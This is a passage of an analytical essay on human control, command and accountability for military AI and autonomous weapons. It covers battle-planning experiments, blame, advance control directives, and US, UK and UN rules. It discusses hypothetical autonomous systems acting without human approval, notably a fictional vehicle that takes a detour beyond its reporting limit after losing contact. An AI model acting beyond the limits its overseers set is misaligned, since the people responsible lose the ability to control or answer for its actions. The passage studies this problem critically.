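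They recommend that planners think a problem through before consulting AI, see the models fail in training, and stop using them whenever they no longer understand the plan. This is sensible, since a person has to brief the plan and answer for it. However, the organisers had already tried to delay the use of Donovan, and the team used it as soon as it could. A rule about when to start using AI may help little unless the team already has its own plan to compare with the AI's.

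### Faster plans in the Air Force's experiments

The US Air Force has published more favourable results. In 2025 it ran three experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). They involved air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. After the first experiment, the Air Force press release *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) quoted the programme's leader as saying that machine support could greatly reduce decision time and improve decisions.

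For each of the next two experiments, six teams from industry and one from the military built software for a particular task. The results below come from the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) and Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026).

| | DASH 2, summer 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose the best available weapon system for a known target | Plan a sequence of actions, such as a long-range strike or moving aircraft to other bases |
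| Machine's speed | Recommendations in under ten seconds | Plans in under a minute |
| People's speed | Not given | About 19 minutes |
| Machine's quality | On par with people | 97 per cent of plans viable, for the best software |
| People's quality | On par with the software | 48 per cent of plans viable |

The gap in DASH 3 is large, but the comparison favours the machines because it sets the best of several programs against typical human performance. Henley gives no figure for the average program or the best human crew. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* adds that Air Force training does not typically cover this kind of scenario, so the 48 per cent may partly reflect unfamiliarity. The simulation also could not fully include the weather, and the organisers introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. All the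 figures come from the programme developing the technology, and neither release gives the number of operators who took part.

In Air Force tests reported in 2025, AI wrote attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but some of the plans were wrong. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude told reporters that a person would have to remain involved "for the foreseeable future" to make sure the plans were viable. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his more cautious remarks with the enthusiasm of a press release issued days earlier.

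Speed makes it harder to do the checking that Claude called for. In DASH 2, two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent ten seconds on each of 6,000 solutions would need almost 17 hours. One algorithm's recommendations were valid only 70 per cent of the time, although a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones. In practice, software would have to rank the solutions, and an officer would look at only the first few.

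The published results mainly rate the machines' output, but a commander also needs to know what people did with it. A program that is right 97 per cent of the time may still be dangerous if operators accept its errors without noticing. The Air Force could measure this by counting how often operators accepted an unworkable plan or rejected a good one. Instead, Henley reports that operators came to trust the software more. One of them, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said some outputs were "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. Donovan's plan was also a starting point, and it misled the War College team because they did not check the missing part soon enough.

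The Air Force has since extended the experiments to space and cyber operations. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that it again observed faster decisions. In *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who runs the programme, says that air battle managers have to prepare for space and cyber operations but have no authority to carry them out. Whoever has that authority will therefore depend on the work of another organisation's people and software. If the plan is wrong, each side may assume that the other has checked it, as the crews did before the Black Hawk shootdown.

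ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a later experiment in which a Space Force officer led a crew that included Air Force battle managers. Major Erik Murdock of the Space Force said integration "happens naturally" when a joint team has common objectives and shared tools. If he is right, written roles matter less than their advocates think. But a crew that works side by side for two weeks can settle most uncertainties by talking, which separate headquarters in a war often cannot do.

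### Whether officers would take orders from a machine

In all these experiments, people were formally in charge. In their 2023 article "Minotaurs, Not Centaurs", the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke considered teams in which machines direct people. Military writers call a team in which a person directs machines a centaur, after the creature with a human head on an animal's body. A team directed by a machine is a minotaur, after the creature with an animal's head on a human body.

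Sparrow and Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, then applied the idea to future officers in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024), which examines the common assumption that junior personnel will trust AI in future wars. They discussed the study on Conversations on Strategy, a US Army War College podcast. According to Kahn and colleagues, this study and a later one by Lushenko found that military personnel trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding" of its proper use and oversight.

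In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) found similar caution among service members, who questioned the merits of teaming up with machines in a hypothetical war against a comparably strong enemy. Their trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, how effective they thought it was, and whether regulators oversaw it. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) uses a conjoint experiment to examine trust in AI for strategic decisions. This method presents people with options that differ in several features at once and infers from their answers which features matter most.

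Surveys like these measure what people say they would accept, without the pressure of a battle or a superior's order. Their behaviour can be quite different, and a team can act like a minotaur without anyone having agreed to it. Nobody at the War College had put Donovan in charge, and the players might well have objected if someone had. Yet they carried out the machine's plan for half an hour, and one of them cited the machine as his authority when others found the flaw.

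### Blame and written roles

Elish argued that the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for an automated system's failure. Devitt (2022) expects the same of military teams. She thinks society will probably punish operators after civilian deaths, while the people who create, deploy and maintain the decision systems face little accountability. She calls such operators "cooked apples", meaning good soldiers whose own organisation has put them in an untenable position, unlike the "bad apples" who kill civilians deliberately.

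Devitt's case is philosophical, but psychologists have tested how people divide blame. In a 2020 experiment by Edmond Awad and colleagues, participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while a person and an automated system shared control. Participants put more blame on whichever one had made an error, but blamed the machine less when both had. This partly supports Elish, because most of the military failures in dispute involve errors by both. But the participants judged short descriptions of imaginary road accidents. Military investigators have far more evidence, as well as reasons to protect a person or a weapon, and the Patriot investigations mostly spared the crews.

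In Devitt's view, people deserve moral blame only if they understood the situation, could have intervened and were free to decide for themselves. Someone with bad information is not blameworthy unless they caused their own ignorance. She distinguishes moral blame from role responsibility, which concerns whose duty it was to act. A written role description can establish whose duty it was, but it cannot give that person the information or time to perform it. An officer whose role description requires checking 1,000 targets in a day has role responsibility for all of them, but it would be unfair to blame the officer for missing an error in the nine-hundredth.

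There is some evidence that clear roles help ordinary teams. A 2009 meta-analysis of team-building by Cameron Klein and colleagues found that setting goals and clarifying roles had the largest effects of the four methods compared. However, these teams consisted of people, and members clarified their roles by discussing their duties with one another, which involves more than receiving a document.

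No published military study appears to test written roles directly. Hepworth and colleagues count determining roles and responsibilities as one of the four functions of mission command, but they illustrate their argument with a fictional scenario. Kahn and colleagues note that standing procedures might instruct soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The resulting errors would be the fault of the senior leaders who approved the procedures, and training individual soldiers would not prevent them. Kahn and colleagues suggest that researchers could study this problem in experiments with teams.

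In such an experiment, researchers could give many crews the same simulated battle and software, with an out-of-date target record planted in the data. Half the crews would also receive a page stating who must check the age of each record and what the software does not check. Researchers would count how many crews caught the error, how many valid targets they rejected and how long they took. They could then describe the same failure to outside observers, with and without mentioning the written duty, and ask whom they blamed. The page might help more crews catch the error, but observers might also put more of the blame on the person it names, even if that person had no time to check.

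If half the crews caught the error without the page and 70 per cent caught it with the page, the experiment would need about 90 crews in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is far more than a single wargame can accommodate, but researchers could reduce the number by planting several errors in each battle.

Interviews would be cheaper. Devitt proposes adding questions about responsibility to the critical decision method, an interview technique in which people go back over a difficult decision step by step. Asking these questions after an exercise could identify officers who have a written duty to stop the machine but do not believe they could do so in time.

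## The proposal to require human command instead of human control

An officer who has a written duty to stop a machine but no time to do it has command without control. One remedy is to require meaningful human control, which would forbid weapons that put people in this position. Under a rival proposal, meaningful human command, commanders would make their decisions beforehand because people often won't be able to step in.

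### The demand for meaningful human control

In this debate, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, credit the British campaign group Article 36 with making meaningful human control central to discussion of such weapons. The group wanted people to control each attack. Human Rights Watch later asked for the same and added that control over the operation as a whole was not enough.

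Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* makes the best case for this demand. It assigns three jobs to a person. The person must act as a fail-safe who helps keep the weapon from attacking indiscriminately. The person must also be in a position where a criminal court could hold him or her responsible. Finally, only a moral agent may decide to kill or injure people or destroy their property, because leaving that decision to a machine offends human dignity. Even a weapon that never made a mistake would fail this last requirement. Because nobody knows well enough how autonomous weapons will behave, Amoroso and Tamburrini would apply the stricter levels of control by default.

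Hepworth and colleagues, who want to replace the idea of human control, take four common conditions for it from earlier studies. Operators need enough training, and clear enough information from the system, to make informed decisions about its use. They must be able to adjust it, switch it off or stop it from attacking a particular target, and have time to understand the situation first. The system must be predictable and reliable, which requires extensive testing. Finally, an accountability framework must cover it from design to retirement. The Patriot officer whose order launched two missiles in 2003 had a means of stopping them, but hardly any chance to use it.

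Some versions of the demand for meaningful human control do not require intervention. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two other tests, which *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) calls the standard account. The system must track, or respond to, the relevant human reasons, and somebody must be able to trace its outcomes to a person who understood what it could do. Critics call the phrase "meaningful human control" vague and impractical, according to Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, prefers "mindful human control".

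Hepworth and colleagues also make a more practical objection, that continuous supervision of a machine requires a radio link, which an enemy can jam. Waiting for a person also loses the speed that made the machine attractive, and they find it paradoxical to buy autonomous systems and then restrict their autonomy. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) likewise describes systems that may be out of contact and act faster than their commanders can intervene. These are good reasons to expect control to be a disadvantage in a war. A campaigner could reply that if a weapon is useful only when nobody can stop it, armed forces should not use it.

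### Devitt's advance control directives

The philosopher Kate Devitt introduced the term "meaningful human command" in a 2023 chapter of the same name. A person watching some systems in real time adds little. Automatic defences against cyber attack act faster than anyone can follow, an underwater drone crossing an ocean at a few knots is too slow for anyone to stay attentive, and a swarm does too many things at once. Devitt therefore asks whether commanders could make their decisions outside real time.

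The proposal adapts the advance care directive, which patients have used since the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding or resuscitation in case they later become unable to decide. An advance control directive would similarly bind an autonomous system. A commander would work through possible situations in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts, running fast systems slowly and slow systems quickly so that people could follow each decision. The commander would then sign a directive for the system to follow whenever it was out of reach.

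Devitt lists nine things to put in it:

- a general description of the system and its vulnerabilities
- the terrain, weather and other conditions it needs
- the missions it may carry out, and their limits
- the legal and other rules that apply
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
- who is responsible for which functions, including the manufacturer
- safety procedures
- how to deal with a damaged machine
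- the records it must keep for a later review

The directive is close to a role description for a machine, with a named person who answers for it. Signing it does not automatically make the commander responsible, because Devitt's conditions for moral blame still apply. The Dutch officers who saw only extracts of the American intelligence on Hawija could hardly have signed a valid directive for the strike.

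Devitt admits that although advance care directives have helped some patients, a great deal of evidence indicates that they make little difference to important outcomes. Illnesses change quickly, and no conversation can cover every possibility. War is at least as unpredictable. She replies that armed forces can limit a machine to functions they can plan for, and that it cannot change its mind or deviate from the actions they have authorised.

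The analogy is also weak because a patient's directive governs what other people do to the patient, who is entitled to accept the risk, while a commander's directive governs what a machine does to people who have not agreed to that risk. The medical precedent therefore shows that someone can make a binding decision in advance, but not that deciding in advance makes it acceptable to harm others. Devitt argues only that if a particular autonomous weapon is justified, it should have a directive.

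She also wants commanders to answer for what their machines fail to do. Her example is an autonomous vessel that comes near a stranded boat carrying Australian citizens, where helping might reveal the vessel's position. A commander who had not thought of this case would have left no instruction for it.

### Mission command for machines

Hepworth and colleagues adopt Devitt's term for a looser arrangement. They extend mission command to machines, so that a machine works out for itself how to carry out its task. It could also split the task and delegate the parts to other machines. Each robot would have the equivalent of a rank, to show what it is fit to do. Accountability would depend more on the whole unit's system of checks and less on whether one operator can override the machine.

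Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that campaigns against autonomous weapons, rejects any such proposal. It told a UN meeting in March that chains of command and control "will and must always be human" (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

Whether machines can take part in mission command depends on which of its principles they can meet. Hepworth and colleagues revise R. J. Bunker's 2020 assessment.

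| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues | Their reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No | A commander can have confidence in a machine, but it cannot trust anyone |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, in a functional sense | It can hold a working model of the mission, without human understanding |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | The intent supplies goals and limits for its software |
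| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | Orders can set the result and leave the method open |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within set bounds | It can solve local problems nobody programmed it for |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | It can calculate and compare risks |

Software has improved a great deal since 2020, but the upgraded ratings rest mainly on a fictional mission that Hepworth and colleagues wrote, in which the machine succeeds. They also acknowledge that researchers have neither defined nor measured a machine's understanding, so nobody can yet check the "yes" for shared understanding.

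It is also doubtful that machines can accept risk, though both assessments grant this in full. A machine can compare a risk with a threshold, but a commander who accepts a risk also agrees to answer for it if things go badly. Pigeau and McCann based their prediction about automated weapons on machines' inability to do this.

The "no" for mutual trust affects the other rows. In the Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues cite, initiative depends on trust between commanders and subordinates. Hepworth and colleagues replace that trust with the commander's confidence in the machine, which comes from testing and certification. Test results are a good guide to situations like the tests, but a subordinate needs initiative mainly in situations that nobody tested.

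### The evacuation vehicle

In the fictional mission, an attack leaves a soldier unconscious and in need of immediate surgery. Headquarters refuses to send aircraft because of anti-aircraft threats. Carrying the soldier out would take others away from the fight, so the commander uses an uncrewed ground vehicle instead.

The vehicle offers three routes. The fastest crosses open ground, the slowest is well hidden, and the third runs partly under trees and may be blocked. The commander chooses the third and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If leaving the planned route would add more than 5 per cent to the travel time, the vehicle must "notify me with a recommendation".

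The vehicle first slows down because it is raising dust. Slowing down adds 2 or 3 per cent, and the commander agrees. The vehicle then finds a fallen tree across the track. The way round adds 7 per cent, so it sends a report, but the message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway. When the vehicle is partway round, the commander receives the notification and replies, "Detour approved".

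| Step | Who held authority | Who or what had control | Who would answer if the soldier died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the vehicle and route | The commander | The commander | The commander, and whoever refused the aircraft |
| Slowing down for dust | The commander, who had delegated small delays | The vehicle, though the commander could object | The commander |
| Reporting the 7 per cent detour | The commander, who had asked to hear of it | The vehicle | The commander, for setting the limit |
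| Taking the detour out of contact | Unclear from the order | The vehicle, following behaviour its designers had built in | The commander for sending it, and those who designed and certified it |
| Receiving approval | The commander | The vehicle, though the commander could redirect it again | The commander, for letting it continue |

The problem is in the fourth step, where Hepworth and colleagues treat the detour as unapproved and beyond the commander's threshold. The order required only a report and a recommendation. It did not say whether the vehicle had to wait for an answer, or what to do if no report could get through. The vehicle's failsafe mode gave it more freedom once contact was lost, so its designers and the people who certified it had settled months earlier a question that the commander may never have considered.

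On a one-hour journey, 5 per cent is three minutes and 7 per cent is four minutes and twelve seconds. If the delay for dust is additional, the total is between five and a half and six minutes. Waiting for the radio to work could easily have taken longer, so the detour was sensible. A human driver would probably have made the same choice, but could have explained it afterwards to an inquiry or to the soldier's family, whereas the vehicle can supply only a log.

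The approval does little to restore control. By the time the commander could say no, turning back might have taken longer than going on. The approval makes the commander answerable for letting the vehicle continue, but not for its decision to set off. The commander would have had nothing to approve if the soldier had died before the message arrived.

Schieman argues in *The Soldier's Share* that soldiers who lose contact can be trusted to work out a reasonable course of action because they deeply understand the commander's intent. He calls it "altogether inappropriate" to extend that trust to a simple autonomous weapon, such as a naval mine. The fictional vehicle is far more capable than a mine, but readers cannot tell from the story whether it understands intent or merely follows a programmed list of priorities.

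Devitt's machine is not allowed to depart from the authorised actions, so on this journey it would have followed the directive's instructions for lost contact. If the directive had none, the soldier might have died in front of the fallen tree, and the commander would have had to account for the omission. Hepworth and colleagues' vehicle is more likely to save the soldier, but it is easier to hold someone responsible for what Devitt's does.

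The example is also easy, because everybody wants the vehicle to arrive and the detour threatens nobody else. Suppose the vehicle carried a gun and had orders to report before firing on a house. If it lost contact while someone was shooting from a window, and it fired, later approval would not undo any harm to a family inside. Hepworth and colleagues intend their approach to cover weapons, but they do not test it on a weapon.

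### Whether anyone is left to blame

People demand human control because they fear that nobody could fairly be blamed for what an autonomous machine does. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. According to *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), he argued that nobody can predict, even in principle, what a learning machine will do, so in some situations no human can be responsible for what it does.

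Robert Sparrow extended the argument to weapons in 2007. In Schieman's account of Sparrow's reasoning, if a highly sophisticated weapon chose its own target and committed what would be a war crime, it would be unjust to hold the engineers, the commander or the machine accountable. The ethics of war requires that someone be responsible for wrongful killing, so on this view armed forces must not use such weapons.

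Hepworth and colleagues reply that people always make a series of decisions before a system is deployed, so a chain of responsibility always exists. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) makes a similar point about Sparrow's commander, who could have chosen not to activate the weapon. Both are right that a person deployed the weapon, but a person usually deserves blame only if they also knew, or should have known, what might happen. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that a long time can pass between authorisation and attack, which allows a commander to disclaim knowledge of what the system did. A very fast system may also cause harm without warning.

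A chain can also be too long to be useful, which is again the problem of many hands. The German research institute GIGA notes in an analysis that the law focuses on the commander who authorises deployment, although responsibility is spread across far more people than one commander can represent.

Schieman has a fuller answer, based on how people already judge commanders. Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq, raped and murdered a girl and killed her family. He had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, yet the army left him on duty. Schieman holds Green's superiors partly to blame, because they should have known that he could not be trusted to tell civilians from enemies. By the same reasoning, a commander who deploys a machine that cannot be trusted to make that distinction is to blame in the same way.

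He finds a precedent in Captor, an American naval mine from the late 1970s that released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. Sailors did not approve individual launches, but commanders were responsible for where and when they laid the mines, and so for the risk to civilian ships.

A court convicted Green of murder, and his superiors' negligence was an additional, smaller wrong. If a machine kills the family, only the negligence remains. Schieman's comparison with Green therefore shows that somebody can be to blame, but not that anyone is as much to blame as a murderer. The philosopher John Danaher calls this a retribution gap. It also exists when a well-maintained shell goes astray, and few people would ban artillery for that reason. The gap is harder to accept when commanders choose to use machines for killings that soldiers would otherwise have had to answer for.

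### Wood's case for limits set beforehand

Nathan Wood, an ethicist at Hamburg University of Technology, goes further than Schieman and argues that a commander can keep meaningful control of a weapon that nobody can recall. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) distinguishes a policy loop, in which people set the weapon's rules, from a firing loop, in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks control over the policy loop is what matters. Requiring human control over every individual attack would amount to banning autonomous weapons, and would also rule out anti-missile defences that armed forces have used for decades.

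Some limits are physical. A weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away, and one with a single grenade cannot bring down a tall building. Commanders can also restrict the area, the time and the kinds of target. Wood gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration, and can tell tanks from cars but not from farm machinery or bulldozers. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland, or send it at night when farmers are indoors. The commander can also require several sensors to agree before it attacks.

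Such limits can greatly reduce wrongful strikes. The weapon in the earlier example mistakes one tractor in twenty for an armoured vehicle. If the commander sends it into the valley at night, when two tractors are out instead of 200, the expected number of wrongful strikes falls from ten to 0.1. A supervisor watching the daytime attack would have to catch 99 per cent of the errors to do as well.

Wood also thinks that people can have less control when they approve a system's recommendations than when they decide in advance what it will do. He calls a weapon "will-extending" when it carries out what its user has decided. Decision-support software can be "will-offloading", because a person who habitually defers to its recommendations has stopped deciding. On this view, an officer who carefully plans a fully autonomous attack may have more control than one who habitually approves a thousand recommended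 targets.

Wood's conditions are that the commander must act in good faith and understand the weapon, and that the weapon must not learn new behaviour in the field. He claims only that armed forces can use autonomous weapons without losing control, not that they should use them.

But Wood sets a low standard for control. He writes that a man who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of his gun but is using it negligently. Most people would say that the man is responsible for where the bullets land because he gave up control over them. Wood's argument is therefore stronger as a case about responsibility. It shows that a commander can be fully answerable for a weapon he can no longer direct, which amounts to command without control.

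Limits set in advance are also only as good as the information behind them. If the UN investigators are right, the missiles at Minab carried out their users' will exactly, but the users relied on an outdated record.

### Schwarz's objections

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, doubts that either proposal settles the ethical problem. In a 2018 article for an ICRC blog, she accepted that agreement on meaningful human control might resolve some questions of legal accountability, but questioned whether people who work with increasingly capable military AI would keep enough agency to make moral decisions. If they would not, adding a person to the process achieves little, whether that person sits at a screen during the attack or signs a directive beforehand.

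Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, writes that a large literature has not closed the responsibility gap in a way that takes moral responsibility seriously. Most of it tries to make systems comply with the law or to build responsibility into their design. She considers that work important but fears it will crowd out ethics, since lawful acts can still be wrong. She traces the word "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return, and infers that responsibility is a relation between people. To her, being responsible means answering to the people affected by the violence and treating them as human beings rather than data points.

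This criticism applies well to Devitt's directive. The directive would record the commander's goals and the manufacturer's responsibilities, but none of its nine headings covers who must explain a death to the victim's family. Armed forces could add a tenth heading for this, but that would not satisfy Schwarz. She also wants people to ask whether current military projects will lead to a more violent future, and no commander can answer that in an order for one mission.

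Her objection is harder to turn into a rule than Wood's limits are. But he asks whether the weapon did what its user wanted, and leaves out her question of what the user owes to the people it was used on.

### Before the action or during it

Supporters of human command and supporters of human control both want trained commanders, tested systems and a person who is accountable for the result. They disagree about whether control exercised before an action can replace the ability to intervene during it.

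The value of being able to intervene depends partly on how much can change after launch. Suppose something important changes with probability *c*, such as refugees entering the target area, and a supervisor would notice and stop the attack in time with probability *d*. The ability to intervene then prevents harm with probability *c* × *d*. If a missile flies for thirty seconds and *c* is 1 per cent, even a perfect supervisor reduces the risk by only one percentage point. For a weapon that searches for six hours, with *c* at 40 per cent, a supervisor who catches half the changes in time reduces it by twenty points.

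Limits set in advance reduce *c*. A commander can shorten the search, shrink the area or choose a time when few civilians are about. Wood accepts that precautions must become more extensive as the time and distance between launch and impact grow. But planners can allow only for changes they have thought of, while a supervisor may recognise one that nobody foresaw. For example, the Dutch pilot in 2014 steered his bomb away from two unidentified vehicles without needing a rule about them. The philosopher Leveringhaus finds that some of the usual ethical arguments fail to distinguish autonomous weapons from older ones, but still considers autonomous weapons problematic because they are not predictable enough.

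The calculation does not affect Amoroso and Tamburrini's claim that only a moral agent may decide to kill. Wood can answer that a person did decide, by ordering the destruction of every armoured vehicle in a given square. Amoroso and Tamburrini may not count such an order as a decision about the particular crew that dies. Artillery practice supports Wood, since officers have long fired at areas without knowing who was in them. His answer is less convincing for weapons that select individual people, which the Red Cross wants states to ban outright.

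Where a radio link works most of the time, armed forces can have both kinds of control, and the remaining dispute is about what the machine should do when the link fails. A rescue vehicle should probably carry on, since stopping could kill its passenger. A weapon searching for targets should normally stop attacking until someone can contact it. Air-defence batteries are the difficult exception, because holding fire against incoming missiles could kill the people the batteries protect.

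## Rules that write down who does what in human-machine teams

When a machine may lose contact with its commander, someone has to decide beforehand what it will do if that happens, and a written rule can specify who. Governments have already written rules for military AI. The American rules assign most of the named duties to senior officials who develop and approve weapons, and few to the analysts, lawyers and operators who prepare a particular strike.

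### The American directive

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons and also semi-autonomous ones, which attack only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

The directive requires both kinds to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment ...". "Appropriate" has no agreed definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on where and how forces use the weapon. Vague wording is reasonable as policy, but operators cannot work out their own duties from it.

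The duties of senior officials are clearer. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before it enters formal development. Three officials must approve it again before forces can use it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intends, or else break off or request further input from an operator. The armed services must test the weapon and certify that its operators have been properly trained. The combatant commanders, who run American operations around the world, may use it only in ways consistent with its testing and approval.

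One design rule addresses a problem Patriot crews had in 2003. The controls must show trained operators which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform, and must give clear feedback on the system's status. If the display had shown that "ready" meant "fire", the tactical director might not have launched two missiles by mistake. A battery like his would probably not need the senior officials' approval today, because the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against very fast or massed attacks. Those weapons still have to meet the requirements for testing, training and controls.

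The directive binds the whole department, but it is an internal order that the department can rewrite. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised version appears to be public. Congress may add its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had approved such rules, but that approval alone does not make them law.

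The memorandum applies to all AI that American national security agencies adopt, including software that only gives advice. It requires these systems to be controllable, and defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This is close to the ordinary military sense of control, but the memorandum does not assign the monitoring to anyone. It is more specific about companies, which must not be able to disable or significantly alter AI that the armed forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. Agencies have to ensure this through contracts or other means.

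### Whether the directive covers targeting software

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems" but covers semi-autonomous weapons that point out possible targets to an operator or rank targets already selected. It could therefore cover a ranking function built into a missile launcher but not the same function sold as a separate program. Just Security finds it unclear where the directive would place AI that proposes courses of action to a commander.

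*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Even then, the three senior officials would not have to approve the software if an operator still selected the targets, because it would count as semi-autonomous.

It would, however, have to meet the rules on testing, training and controls. Before the strike on the school in Minab, some staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence, but its maker says it was not meant to do that. Under the directive's rule on controls, the software would have had to make clear which tasks it performed and which it left to staff. CSIS's proposal is worth adopting for that reason alone.

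### British and international texts

The British Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, an internal policy from 2024, covers AI throughout defence, a wider scope than the American directive's. It requires the main parts of the ministry to appoint senior officers for responsible AI. These officers oversee risks across many projects, which is a different job from checking a single target.

The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an expert panel the Dutch government set up, published its report in 2025. The report also covers more than weapons, but it could only make recommendations. Governments would have to turn them into orders before any officer had a duty to follow them.

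Countries have negotiated over autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. An expert group of government representatives agreed on the elements of a possible instrument before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The group did not decide whether the instrument should be binding.

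The conference did not decide either. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Seven countries, not led by any major military power, had formally proposed negotiating a treaty. Decisions require consensus, so a single country can block them. Russia's procedural objections also forced the organisers to cancel several meetings that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

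On 21 November, after negotiating all night, the delegates gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should bind states. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that, the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations.

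| Instrument | Who gets duties | Main duties | Does it bind? | Decision-support systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Senior officials, the armed services, combatant commanders, operators | Approve, test, train, and use weapons as approved | Yes, within the department, with waivers | Only as part of a weapon system |
| UK JSP 936 | Senior officers for responsible AI | Oversee the risks of AI projects | Yes, as the ministry's internal policy | Yes |
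| Global Commission report | Nobody directly | Recommendations to governments and others | No | Yes, as part of military AI in general |
| UN expert group's text | States, if they adopt it | To be settled by 2028 | Undecided | Not if a person must approve each target |

A binding UN instrument would be a considerable achievement because it would apply to rival armed forces at the same time. But it would bind states, and each state would still have to decide which officer does what. The negotiations also concern autonomous weapons, and a treaty limited to those would not have applied at Minab, where people approved the target.

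### The argument for role descriptions

People who call for a human decision often don't specify which human should make it. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), researchers at the Dutch research organisation TNO, address this problem in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*. In military command, they write, "there is no single moral decision maker". They cite an analysis that divides the process into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the attack itself. They define a moral decision as one that affects human values such as safety, privacy or physical integrity, including a decision to hold back or to leave the choice to someone else. People at every level make such decisions, using the information available to them at the time.

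One reason to write roles down is to make sure that the person with authority over a decision also has the information to make it. Van Diggelen and colleagues retell an American colonel's account from Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting from the roof of a small apartment building, and the American soldiers below don't know whether families are inside. The soldiers can call in artillery or an air strike, enter the building, or withdraw.

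Suppose that soldiers can see the roof of a building, and a drone crew at headquarters watched children go into it that morning. If the soldiers request an air strike and headquarters simply sends it, the children may die even though the Americans as a whole had enough information to save them. A role description could require headquarters to report what it knows about a building before anyone approves a strike on it, and could give the authority to approve the strike to the person who receives both the soldiers' and headquarters' accounts.

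According to Devitt, Miller defined meaningful human control in 2020 as whatever control commanders need to meet their legal duty to prevent and suppress violations by their forces. Anyone writing a role description can start from this definition, because under it the necessary information depends on what the commander has to prevent.

Written roles can also assign checks that each party might otherwise leave to another. At Minab, for example, nobody has publicly identified an office responsible for checking the old record. The role description should name one person for each check and the evidence that person must examine. A second reviewer should have to start from the original images, not the first reviewer's conclusion.

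A third use of written rules is to settle what happens when people and machines lose contact. Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise as it arises. Prior control gives people time to think, but they may know much more about the situation in real time, when they have only seconds to decide. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for late adjustments. This leaves a gap if the situation changes and nobody can make the adjustment.

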